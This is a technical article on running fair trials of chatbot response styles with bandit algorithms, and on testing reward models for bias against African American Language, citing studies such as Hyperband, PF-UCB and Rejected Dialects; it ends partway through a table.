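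In Denrell's formula, the bias is larger when the first sample is small, so it matters most for averages based on few ratings. Suppose a trial gives a style 1,000 more ratings only if its first 100 average above its true average. The pooled average will be about 0.02 too low in expectation. If the developer makes the same decision separately for the minority, with 10 ratings at first and 100 possible later, the minority's average will be about 0.05 too low.

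Denrell finds that if an unlucky style stays in the trial at lower traffic, the bias eventually disappears as samples accumulate, though it can be considerable before then. Slivkins describes two algorithms that work this way. Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random in a small share of rounds. UCB1 always plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end, so it returns to a neglected arm if the leader's upper end falls far enough.

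The hot stove effect can remove minority styles that would do well on the pooled average if the trial measured them properly. It does not explain why B is removed in the running example, where the estimates are correct.

When the measure counts how much people are pleased, a minority style may earn large rewards from a few people. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) explains why successive elimination handles this badly. An arm that often gives small rewards soon has a positive average, while a better arm that rarely gives large ones may still have a total of zero. For example, if a developer scores styles by revenue, one style might lead one user in ten to spend $1, and another might lead one user in a thousand to buy a $200 subscription. The second style earns twice as much per user on average, but there is a 61% chance that it will have earned nothing after 500 users. Hoeffding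 intervals that allowed for a $200 purchase would prevent a hasty decision, but they would need about 30 million trials of each style to separate the two.

### Why early stopping usually works elsewhere

The strongest evidence in favour of early pruning comes from hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training a model, such as its size or how fast it learns. Testing each combination means training a model, so researchers save time by stopping unpromising runs early. Racing, an early form of this idea, trains candidates in parallel and stops each one once there is enough statistical evidence against it. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, trace it to 1994.

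Aggressive stopping has a good record. Jamieson and Talwalkar found that successive halving typically matched the accuracy of baseline methods about ten times faster. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) tested a much more aggressive rule. They sampled 200 combinations of settings, trained each model for one epoch (a single pass through the training data), and trained only the best three for the full 100 epochs. This took about 500 epochs instead of 20,000. Across 17 datasets, the final model was usually about as good as the best from training all 200 fully, though on some datasets the difference was statistically significant.

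Early pruning works only if early and late rankings agree well enough. Egele and colleagues note that methods based on successive halving rest on the implicit assumption that the learning curves of discarded models will not later cross those of the survivors. When curves cross, these methods discard models that start slowly and finish well, a problem called short-horizon bias. In their experiments, some of the best final models already ranked among the best after one epoch, while many others were hopeless from the start. On three of the datasets, about 80% of the models did worse than always giving the same answer. They tested only fully connected networks, a simple type, so the result may not extend to every kind of model.

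The search could succeed as long as some of the best models led early. It could drop a slow starter without harm because a fast starter of similar quality took its place. Franceschi and colleagues observe that hyperparameter search in practice usually aims to find reasonably good settings quickly, rather than the best ones. For that purpose, two models with the same accuracy are interchangeable.

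Response styles are not interchangeable, so if the rule drops one, the surviving style with the highest average score may do nothing for the people who wanted the dropped style. The defence of early pruning is therefore stronger when the rule drops one of several versions of a conversational style than when it drops the only version. Once a developer has removed rambling and unsafe styles, fewer obvious failures remain, so further cuts are harder to make correctly.

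Early and late rankings of styles could disagree because there are too few early ratings, as in the first round of halving above, or because opinions change with use. One user may enjoy a chatty assistant on Monday and find it tiresome by Friday, while another may need a week to discover that it answers follow-up questions well. A developer can test for disagreement by keeping a few dropped styles in a trial until the end and comparing the early and final rankings. Systems that reject half-written responses similarly depend on early scores agreeing with final ones.

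In the running example, the early ranking agrees with the late one. By the standards of hyperparameter search, dropping B early is the right decision, and it saves the developer money.

### Hedging with Hyperband

With a fixed budget, a developer can try many styles briefly or a few styles thoroughly. The better choice depends on how soon good styles can be told apart from bad ones, which the developer usually doesn't know. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method of the same name that avoids having to choose. It runs successive halving several times, and each run, called a bracket, uses a different number of candidates and a different delay before the first cut.

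One of their examples has five brackets and keeps the best third of the candidates at each cut. If one unit of resource is 20 ratings, a trial of styles that follows the same plan looks like this.

| Styles at the start | Ratings of each before the first cut | Of which from the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 20 | 2 |
| 27 | 60 | 6 |
| 9 | 180 | 18 |
| 6 | 540 | 54 |
| 5 | 1,620 | 162 |

In the last bracket, every style gets its full 1,620 ratings before any comparison. A style whose quality shows only after many ratings has its best chance there, while the first bracket tries more styles. Hyperband returns the candidate with the best result from any bracket. All the brackets together take about 34,000 ratings, roughly four times as many as the first bracket alone.

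When Li and colleagues used Hyperband to tune a small image-recognition network, the second most aggressive bracket did best, and Hyperband came close to it without anyone having to know in advance which bracket that would be. In three larger experiments, the most aggressive bracket did far better than every other method on two datasets and almost tied for first on the third. Repeating that bracket would have been better than hedging across brackets in those experiments, but the developer could not have counted on that beforehand.

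The hedge works against style B, which is more certain to lose in more cautious brackets. Every bracket ranks styles by their pooled averages, and a longer trial measures those averages more precisely. If A and B are both in the first bracket, B will be ahead of A by luck about 18% of the time after 20 ratings. In the last and most cautious bracket, after 1,620 ratings, B will almost never be ahead.

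Hyperband hedges against not knowing how long to wait, but B's problem is the quantity that the rule compares. *Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) adapts successive elimination to compare a different quantity, looking for the group of arms whose worst member has the highest average. If each arm is a style paired with a group of users, and the pairs for each style form one group of arms, the rule ranks styles by their approval rate among their least satisfied group of users. With the strong preference, it would keep B, whose lower approval rate is 0.55, and drop A, whose lower rate is 0.30. With the original preference, both styles have a lower rate of 0.55, so the rule would have no basis for dropping either.

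## Running trials that take account of user groups

Much of the research on fairness in bandits concerns decisions about people. When a bank chooses which loan applicants to fund, the applicants are the arms, so a rule that is fair to the arms is also fair to people. With response styles, the arms are ways of answering, and the people affected are the users. An algorithm can treat style B fairly during a trial and still end up giving style A to the users who prefer B.

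### Rules that are fair to styles

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) calls an algorithm fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never gives one arm a higher chance of selection than another unless that arm's true average reward is higher. The algorithm doesn't know the true averages, so it has to choose between two arms with equal probability until it has enough data to tell which is better.

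The FairBandits algorithm puts a confidence interval around each arm's average and links any two arms whose intervals overlap. It then chooses at random among the arms connected, directly or through other arms, to the one with the highest upper bound, and permanently drops the rest.

Suppose a trial's intervals are now 0.62 to 0.74 for style A, 0.56 to 0.66 for a third style, C, and 0.50 to 0.60 for B. Successive elimination would drop B because B's whole interval lies below A's. FairBandits keeps B because C's interval overlaps both of the others. The data have not yet shown that A is better than C or that C is better than B, so the algorithm has to play A as often as C and C as often as B.

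This caution slows learning. In the hardest cases with k arms, any fair algorithm needs on the order of k³ rounds before its average regret starts to fall, while an ordinary UCB algorithm needs on the order of k. For 16 styles, k³ is 4,096. The true averages in these cases are roughly 1/(3k) apart, so telling neighbours apart takes on the order of k² ratings of each, and until then a fair algorithm has to sample all k arms equally often.

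The protection also depends on the trial including styles between A and B. With only those two, FairBandits drops B as soon as their intervals separate, just as successive elimination would.

Another approach is to guarantee each arm a minimum share of the trial. Russo and Vannella (2024), in *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, calculate how much longer it then takes to find the best arm. In their model, the fastest way to compare two arms is to give each half the ratings, so a 10% minimum for B would not lengthen the trial. Minimums lengthen it substantially when there are many bad candidates. Suppose two of 16 styles are close rivals and the other 14 are far worse. A 5% minimum for every style uses 70% of the ratings on those 14, and by their formula the trial takes about 3.3 times as long.

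A minimum share protects a style from an unlucky start, but it doesn't guarantee ratings from any particular group. If style B gets 5% of 10,000 ratings, only about 50 of those 500 will come from the minority.

*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) deals with feedback that is biased against a whole class of arms. In its example, a lender sees each borrower's down payment at once but learns only much later whether the borrower repaid the loan. If down payments make one class of applicants look worse than they are, a lender who learns from down payments will fund too few applicants from that class. The paper's algorithm estimates each class's average reward and corrects individual scores by the difference.

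Raters might similarly mark down every answer written in a dialect, whatever its content. If formal styles average 0.66 and dialect styles average 0.58, the correction adds the difference of 0.08 to each dialect style's score. A dialect style at 0.62 would then score 0.70 and beat a formal style at 0.68.

The correction assumes that the two classes are equally good on average, which cannot be checked from the ratings. Raters may mark dialect down out of prejudice or because they find it hard to read, and the low scores look the same either way. In simulations with ten arms, half of them in the disadvantaged class, Schumann and colleagues' algorithm chose that class about half the time after exploration ended. On real data about household incomes and criminal risk scores, they couldn't measure the true regret because the data contained no unbiased reward for comparison. The method also needs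 several styles in each class, because if A and B were each a separate class, it would assume that they were equally good.

All these methods can delay the removal of B, and some can prevent a mistaken removal. But they still score each style by its average over all users, so they don't change the outcome in the running example, where B's low pooled average is accurate.

### How one group's data affect another

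A large group can change how well an algorithm serves a small one, even when both want the same thing. Raghavan and colleagues show this with a navigation app that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either, so the algorithm has a choice for only one driver in 400.

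The analysis covers LinUCB, a relative of UCB1 that predicts rewards from the features of each option. Both algorithms favour options with little data. When the majority uses the app, the top bridge has far more data, so LinUCB sends drivers who can take either bridge to the bottom one. When only the minority uses the app, the bottom bridge has more data, so LinUCB sends those drivers to the top one.

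If the top bridge is faster, minority regret stays below a constant when the minority is alone, but grows at least in proportion to √T when the majority is present. If the bottom bridge is faster, the two results swap, so the majority's presence helps. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come close to the better of the two results in every case. The bridges differ in expected reward by only 1/√T, and detecting that gap takes on the order of T observations, so the trial ends before any algorithm can reliably tell which bridge is faster.

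The harm in this example is small in absolute terms. With a million drivers, the gap is 0.001 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice. Sending all of them the wrong way reduces the total reward by 2.5 units.

Varied data can remove even this harm. Raghavan and colleagues add a little random noise to the features of every option and assume the reward is a weighted sum of those features. They study a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best and updates its estimates in batches. On average, it serves the minority almost as well as any algorithm could, with or without the majority's data. The noise makes this possible because each choice also provides information about options the algorithm didn't pick. For response styles, the features might be length and warmth. If ordinary answers already vary a little in both, ratings of slightly warmer versions of A help predict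 how users would rate B. The guarantee weakens as the noise gets smaller.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the bridge example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges depends on the length of the trial. If the gap stays fixed and the trial continues indefinitely, the algorithm learns which bridge is faster, and the majority's presence can only help. They are right about the long run, but they also accept that the majority can do harm early on, and a developer who tests response styles for two weeks may never get past that stage.

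### Sharing the cost of exploration

Baek and Farias identify another kind of unfairness, which does last. Suppose phone users can get option X or Y, and desktop users can get X or Z. The average rewards are 0 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.7 for Z. The algorithm has to try X sometimes to find out that it is bad. Each try loses an average reward of 0.5 for a phone user and 0.7 for a desktop user, so the policy that loses the least reward tries X only on phone users.

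Under any policy with the lowest possible total regret in the long run, a group whose best option is worse than every other group's provably gains nothing from the shared trial compared with learning on its own. A standard UCB algorithm produces this result without anyone intending it. Suppose a phone user gets option X once the upper end of X's confidence interval passes 0.5, and a desktop user gets it only at 0.7. While nobody is getting X, the upper end slowly rises. When it passes 0.5, a phone user gets X and the interval shrinks again, so the upper end almost never reaches 0.7.

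Their remedy is the Nash bargaining solution from economics. A group's gain is the regret it avoids by sharing a trial instead of learning alone, and the policy maximises the sum of the logarithms of these gains. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the policy gives each group some gain whenever it can. The PF-UCB algorithm implements this by estimating how much of the testing each group should bear, and giving a group an uncertain option only while that group has done less than its share. In a 3,000-round simulation of the example above, this raised total regret by 4.7%.

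Baek and Farias also limit how much of the total gain fairness can cost. With G groups, the fair policy keeps at least

r(2√G − 1)/G

of the largest possible total gain. To find r, take the most that each group could gain without making another group worse off than it would be alone, and divide the smallest of these amounts by the largest. If r is 1, the policy keeps at least 91% of the gain with two groups and 53% with ten. For a fixed r, the guaranteed share falls roughly as 1/√G. The corresponding guarantee for a policy that maximises the smallest gain falls faster, as 1/G.

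The actual loss may be much smaller. When Baek and Farias assigned options to groups at random, the median loss was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. In a deliberately lopsided arrangement, it was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

They also applied the policy to the records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. The task was to learn which of three dose ranges suited each patient. With patients grouped by race, the fair policy raised the gain of the group that had benefited least from 7.6 to 24.6. The gain of the group that had benefited most fell from 69.2 to 49.4, and the total fell by less than 1%. With patients grouped by age, patients under 70 gained 18% more, those 70 or over gained 11% less, and the total fell by about 6%. These are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records, so they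 don't show what would happen in a real trial of limited length.

Raghavan and colleagues, like Baek and Farias, assume that an option is equally good for everyone who can use it. In the bridge and phone examples, the groups differ only in which options they can get. That assumption could fit a voice assistant that cannot present bullet points, but it doesn't fit groups of users who want different styles, as in the running example, where everyone can get both.

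Disagreement between user groups can do far more harm than the effect in the bridge example. If a developer gives everyone A, the minority's shortfall of 0.20 adds up to 20,000 lost approvals over a million answers. The loss doesn't shrink as the trial goes on, and sharing the burden of exploration more fairly would not reduce it.

### Giving a small group more weight

The developer has to record each group's ratings separately and decide how to combine them to take account of disagreement. In *A/B/n Testing with Control in the Presence of Subpopulations*, Russac, Katsimerou and colleagues (2021) describe tests that compare several new versions of a product with the current one. The tests score each version by a weighted sum of its averages in the subpopulations, and the weights need not match the subpopulations' sizes.

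If the minority's ratings have weight w and the majority's have weight 1 − w, the scores in the running example are 0.70 − 0.15w for A and 0.55 + 0.20w for B, so B wins once w exceeds 0.43. If the minority has the strong preference, with approval rates of 0.30 for A and 0.80 for B, B wins once w exceeds 0.23. B wins in both cases if the groups have equal weight.

Russac and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. In the first, the experimenter can choose which subpopulation each rating comes from. In the second, the experimenter can only see which one it came from. In the third, the experimenter doesn't know and has only the pooled average.

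Choosing raters by group helps most when the groups' weights differ from their population shares. Suppose two groups have equal weight and equally noisy ratings, but the minority supplies only 10% of the traffic. Under Russac and colleagues' formula for comparing two versions, a test on natural traffic needs about 2.8 times as many ratings as one that takes half its ratings from the minority. If the developer only wants to know what the minority prefers, a test on natural traffic needs ten times as many ratings as one with minority raters alone. When the weights match the population shares and the ratings are equally noisy, choosing raters by group doesn't help.

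Oversampling the minority can also change the result by accident. If half the raters come from the minority, a plain average weights the two groups equally, so A scores 0.625, B scores 0.65, and B wins. To estimate approval among all users, the developer has to average each group separately and then combine the two averages with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

Russac and colleagues also tested their methods on about 14 million observations from a real website experiment that compared two new versions of a page component with the current one. Their adaptive methods brought the estimated risk of a wrong answer down to 10% before the data ran out. An even split between the versions still had an estimated risk of 67%, although it too gave the right answer. The subpopulations were four times of day, weighted by their share of traffic. The test therefore supports adaptive sampling, but it doesn't show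 how well oversampling works for a group with unusual tastes.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Wang and Scarlett illustrate the max-min grouped bandit with packages of products, which customers may judge by the worst item, and sets of computers, where the slowest machine delays the whole job. When applied to users as before, with each style paired with each user group, the bandit protects whichever group a style serves worst.

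The running example has four such pairs. The algorithm collects ratings for every pair and stops sampling a pair once the other pair for the same style clearly scores lower. It drops a style once that style's lowest score is clearly below another style's lowest score.

With the strong preference, the decisive gap is between the minority's 0.30 for A and the majority's 0.55 for B. Separating these two rates with the simple 95% intervals used earlier for successive elimination takes about 118 ratings for each. The algorithm can stop asking the majority about A after about 46 ratings, so the whole trial takes around 400 if the developer can choose whom to ask. If the ratings come from natural traffic, the trial needs about 1,180 ratings of each style to collect 118 of each from the minority.

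The two styles tie under the original preference, so the trial has no natural end. Wang and Scarlett's guarantee requires a single best answer. A developer therefore needs a tie-break, which then decides the outcome. Choosing the higher pooled average gives A, while choosing the higher score in the better-served group gives B.

The max-min rule also gives great power to a group that dislikes most answers in every style. Suppose 1% of users approve of 20% of answers in style A and 21% in style B, and everyone else approves of both styles far more often. The rule chooses B because of that one percentage point, whatever the other 99% prefer. A developer can avoid this by measuring how far each style's approval rate in a group falls below that of the group's favourite style, and choosing the style whose largest shortfall across groups is smallest. The shortfall for the 1% under A would be only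 one percentage point.

### What each objective chooses

The numbers in brackets are overall approval rates among all users in the running example.

| Objective | Original preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled average | A (0.685) | A (0.66) |
| Highest average with equal weight for each group | B (0.57) | B (0.575) |
| Highest approval in the worst-served group | Tie | B (0.575) |
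| Smallest shortfall from a group's favourite style | B (0.57) | B (0.575) |
| Both styles, matched to users | A and B (0.705) | A and B (0.71) |

With the strong preference, giving everyone B raises the minority's approval by 0.50 and lowers the majority's by 0.15. Because the majority is nine times as large, overall approval falls by 0.085. Giving everyone B may still be worth it if minority users disapprove because they can't understand an answer, while majority users disapprove only because they find it too chatty. An approval button doesn't record these reasons, so the developer needs to ask some users why they disapproved.

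Equal approval rates would be a poor objective, because a developer could achieve them by giving the majority worse answers. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, argue that in settings such as medicine, each group wants to be treated well, and treating one group worse doesn't help another. They want the system to do nearly as well for each group as the best available rule for that group.

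If the groups disagree, there may be no single style that meets that standard, but a system that keeps both styles can. In the running example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority earns higher overall approval than any single style, and neither group gives anything up. The developer must then maintain two styles and find out which users want which.

### Keeping more than one winner

Russac and colleagues' test can already have several winners, since it is designed to find every version that beats the current one. If A is the current style, the developer can run the analysis separately for each group by putting all the weight on that group. B then beats A among the minority but not among the majority.

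Keeping the two styles with the highest pooled averages may not help the minority. Suppose style C is a close variant of A, with an approval rate of 0.69 in the majority and 0.56 in the minority. Its pooled average is 0.677, far above B's 0.57, so a top-two rule keeps A and C. But the majority still slightly prefers A, and the minority's approval rises by only 0.01. Adding C therefore raises overall approval by 0.001, compared with 0.02 for adding B.

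After choosing the first style, the developer should select each additional style by how much it would add to those already kept. For each group, that is the group's share of users multiplied by the improvement over the best style it already has. The developer can stop when the next style would add too little to justify maintaining it, though a small group may still deserve its own style if the gain to each person is large.

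Keeping both styles works only if they reach the right people. Suppose a system gives B to a share s of the minority and, by mistake, to a share f of the majority. With the original preference, overall approval is

0.685 + 0.02s − 0.135f.

Even if every minority user gets B, the gain disappears once about 15% of the majority gets it too. With the strong preference, there is still a gain when up to 37% of the majority gets B by mistake. Accurate matching is especially important when the minority is small, because even a low error rate in the majority affects many people.

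### When the groups are unknown

A developer usually has no list of who prefers conversational answers, and this is hard to infer reliably from ratings. Suppose each user rates ten answers in each style, and the system gives B to anyone who approved of more B answers than A answers. With the original preference, this rule gives B to about 77% of the minority, but also to 17% of the majority. Two thirds of the people who get B are then majority users, and overall approval is 0.677, compared with 0.685 when everyone gets A.

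A stricter rule, which requires B to win by at least three approvals, does better. The system finds only 41% of the minority but moves just 3% of the majority to B. Overall approval rises to 0.689, achieving about a fifth of the possible improvement. This rule still requires 20 ratings per person. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as in the coding-assistant study described earlier, the average user would have to receive more than 3,000 answers to give 20 ratings.

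It is much easier to let users choose the tone or length with a setting. They then identify themselves, and the developer doesn't have to know why they want B. If half the minority switches to B and nobody else does, overall approval rises to 0.695. But some users will never find the setting, and others won't know they would like B until they have tried it. Occasionally showing both answers side by side, with an option to keep the preferred style, would help with both problems.

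People can also belong to several groups. Beginners may want long answers and people using screen readers may want short ones, but some beginners use screen readers. Blum and Lykouris handle overlapping groups with a method called sleeping experts. Each expert is a rule that applies only to some people, such as "give beginners long answers". The method combines the experts so that it does nearly as well for each group as that group's own rule.

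This is possible because a good answer for someone in two groups counts equally for both. If beginners who use screen readers prefer short answers, giving them short answers improves the overall results for both beginners and screen-reader users. Blum and Lykouris prove that such a guarantee can be impossible when a person counts differently in different groups. In their example, a group's error is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so the weight of each mistake depends on who else is in the group.

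Blum and Lykouris's method requires knowing which groups each person belongs to, and the basic version also requires knowing how every rule would have performed. In a style trial, a user who sees only A doesn't reveal how they would have rated B. With two styles, showing both answers and asking for a rating of each would supply the missing information. They also extend the method to cases such as lending, where the lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by granting the loan. But one of their three solutions has an error that grows with the whole population, so its guarantee may mean little for a small group.

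Some group labels are too sensitive to use freely. Russac and colleagues warn that a company could use subpopulation data to target people's behaviour or characteristics, and that experimenters may need to choose methods that use less of it. A developer who records no groups at all has only the pooled average. As a compromise, the developer can collect labels only from a panel of paid raters who agree to provide them, use the panel's ratings to decide which styles to keep, and then offer those styles to everyone as a setting without recording users' groups. It is often enough to ask raters what kind of answers they like, which predicts their choice of style more directly than age or ethnicity does.

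### Choosing a design

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, the easiest improvement is to stratify, which means calculating a separate average for each group. This takes no extra ratings, and it shows whether any group prefers a style with a low pooled average. The developer should define the groups before looking at the results, because among many small groups, some will seem to prefer a losing style by chance.

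If a group is too small for its preference to be measured clearly, the developer can oversample it. If half the raters come from the minority, about 370 ratings of each style are enough to establish the minority's original preference, instead of the 1,845 needed on natural traffic. The developer then has to reweight the ratings to match the population before calculating overall approval.

Requiring a minimum number of ratings per group prevents pruning before this evidence is available. The developer can set the minimum with the earlier formula, 7.38/d², where d is the smallest difference in approval that would change the decision. For a difference of 0.10, the minimum is about 740 ratings of each style. If the developer can't collect that many, keeping B at low traffic is safer than deleting it.

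If the evidence shows that groups want different styles, the developer should keep both, provided users can choose between them or the system can accurately match users to styles. If the product can offer only one, the developer has to choose an objective, preferably before the trial, when nobody knows which style it will favour. If that objective weights the groups equally, for instance, the developer should be prepared to ship B to everyone even though 90% of users prefer A.

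## Testing the reward model before using it as a filter

Many developers score candidate answers with a reward model and discard the low scorers before the trial, so a style can disappear without any user seeing it. Confidence intervals and minimum numbers of ratings don't prevent this because users never rate the discarded answers, so the developer has to test the reward model itself.

### How comparisons become one score

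To build a typical reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe the usual training method, which fits the formula from the first section to people's choices. The formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

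−ln σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose raters in the running example compare one answer in style A with one in style B. Each rater picks the answer they approve of, and picks at random if they approve of both or neither. If approval of one answer is independent of approval of the other, majority raters pick A 57.5% of the time and minority raters pick it 40% of the time. With 90% majority raters and 10% minority raters, A wins 55.75% of all comparisons.

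Training raises A's score relative to B's each time a rater chooses A and lowers it each time a rater chooses B. These updates balance when σ(gap) equals 0.5575, which puts A ahead by ln(0.5575/0.4425), or about 0.23. A model trained only on the minority's choices would put B ahead by 0.41. Even if minority raters chose B every time, A would still win 51.75% of the pooled comparisons and lead by 0.07.

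The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores would leave it unchanged. Scores for different prompts may therefore not be comparable. A developer who applies one fixed cutoff to all prompts could discard nearly every answer to one prompt and keep nearly every answer to another. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately avoids this problem.

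### What a cutoff does to a small gap

Suppose 20% of the candidates are in style B, scores within each style are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and B's average is half a standard deviation below A's. The gap of 0.23 would equal half a standard deviation if the standard deviation were 0.46.

If the developer keeps only answers that score at least one standard deviation above A's average, 15.9% of A answers and 6.7% of B answers pass. That leaves about 1,269 A answers and 134 B answers out of 10,000 candidates, so B's share falls from 20% to 9.5%. Raters chose B in 44% of comparisons, but the filter more than halves its share because a small difference in average scores produces a large difference in the proportion of answers above a high cutoff.

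| Cutoff relative to A's average | A answers that pass | B answers that pass | B's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 84.1% | 69.1% | 17.0% |
| At A's average | 50.0% | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.6% | 6.4% |

Coverage falls even further. If the developer generates 16 independent candidates per prompt, 97% of prompts have at least one B answer before filtering. With the cutoff one standard deviation above A's average, only 19% still have one afterwards, so later trials can't include B for about four in five prompts. By comparison, 89% of prompts still have an A answer.

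Average scores alone don't determine how many of a style's answers pass the filter. If B's scores had a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as A's, 15.9% of B answers would pass despite the lower average, and B would keep its 20% share. If the two averages were equal but B's standard deviation were only 0.8 times A's, B's share would fall to 14.3%. A developer should therefore measure how many answers in each style pass the cutoff the filter will actually use.

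Some of this loss may be justified. If B answers are more often wrong or unclear, the filter should remove more of them. But a low score can also reflect the majority's taste, or features of the text that no reader cares about. Research on dialect gives some idea of how often such irrelevant features lower scores.

### Rewriting the same text in a dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They compared AAL with White Mainstream English, their term for what other researchers usually call Standard American English.

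Their main material came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. After removing the coding questions, they had 1,843 examples. They translated the prompts and answers into AAL with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They counted a reward model as correct if it scored the better answer higher, and they assumed that the better answer stayed better after translation.

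All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version. The drops averaged 4 percentage points and ranged from 1 to 7, and 12 of them were statistically significant. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the translated version it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed the PIN, so a filter using those scores would have kept the wrong answer.

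Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two varieties. Every model gave mainstream English higher scores on average, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03. An effect size divides an average difference by a measure of spread. If that measure is the spread of the paired differences, as is usual for a paired test, the middle value of 0.65 means the mainstream version scored higher in about three quarters of pairs. The filter example uses a different unit, the spread of scores among different answers, so these effect sizes can't be used directly in that calculation.

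Writing the prompt in AAL made little difference. All 17 models still scored answers in mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85, compared with 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was also in mainstream English. Preference tuning with these scores would therefore teach a chatbot to answer AAL in mainstream English.

Some AAL speakers may prefer answers in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one using standard English, including on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. A developer therefore has to ask people who write in a dialect which answers they prefer. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because a user who writes in AAL still wants the better answer.

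### When people wrote the text

The preference for mainstream English largely disappeared on 2,365 human-written pairs. Most of these paired an AAL tweet with a person's mainstream English rewrite. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAL. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, the model with the 0.65 effect, had an effect of 0.47 in favour of mainstream English on the translated answers.

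A second analysis, which used ratings of how strongly each human-written text resembled AAL, was just as divided. Nine models gave lower scores to texts that resembled AAL more strongly, and the other eight gave them higher scores.

Translation errors may explain part of the difference. In earlier research, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer in the study contains "uploat" instead of "upload". A reward model might give such text a lower score because it looks misspelled, and it might score the writing of real AAL speakers differently.

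The human-written pairs have problems too. Tweets don't resemble chatbot answers, and they had no prompts, so the researchers scored each one as a reply to an empty prompt. Neither set shows how a reward model would score a helpful answer written by an AAL speaker, and Mire and colleagues call for a dataset that would.

The results show that a developer can't measure bias against a dialect with machine-translated text alone. The same caution applies to other styles, because a test text may score low for caricaturing a style rather than for using it.

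### Changing the question and keeping the answer

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) instead changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, once after the Standard American English version of each problem and once after the version in African American Vernacular English (another name for AAL).

Five of the ten models scored the answer significantly higher after the standard version, and three scored it significantly higher after the dialect version. Dividing the reported test statistics by the square root of the sample size gives effect sizes from 0.42 in favour of standard English to 0.31 in favour of the dialect.

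The direction also varied between tasks. These are the average differences across the ten models, where a positive number means a higher score after the standard version.

| Task | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The four figures average about 0.06, so a developer who looked only at the overall result could miss a much larger difference on algorithm problems. The base model also mattered. Of two reward models from the research institute Ai2 built on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the one using the plain version favoured standard English by 0.41, while the one using the instruction-tuned version favoured the dialect by 0.19.

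These differences may matter less than they seem to. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so rewording a question can raise or lower the scores of all its answers together without changing which one ranks first. The shift does harm when the developer uses one fixed cutoff for all prompts, because fewer answers then survive for people whose dialect lowers the scores. Yang's test measured the size of the shift but not whether the ranking of answers changed.

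Yang also scored single words and word fragments as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect, so this is weak evidence about style. But it shows that a developer can't predict a whole answer's score from the scores a reward model gives single words.

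The two studies show that dialect can change a reward model's scores even when the meaning stays the same. The direction of the change depends on the model, the task and the source of the text, so the studies don't support a general rule that reward models penalise AAL. The drop in accuracy is the most consistent result, since it appeared in all 17 models, but it rests on translated text and Yang didn't test it. Developers have to measure bias on the reward model and tasks they will use, because they can't take its size or direction from published work.

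### When raters disagree

Dialect studies can check scores against answers that are clearly better or worse, but many differences in style have no such standard because readers like different things. *Artificial Hivemind* presents unusually detailed ratings of what readers like for Infinity-Chat, its dataset of open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots.

For each of 50 questions, 25 people rated each of 15 varied responses from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. For the same questions, 25 people also compared 10 pairs of responses per question, giving 12,500 judgements. Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per item, too few to distinguish real disagreement from one careless rater.

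The researchers then compared the average human judgement of each pair with the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores. They did this for all 500 pairs, for the 75% that raters most often called similar in quality, and for the 75% with the most disagreement. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the score differences put the pairs in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship.

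| Reward model | All pairs | Most similar in quality | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
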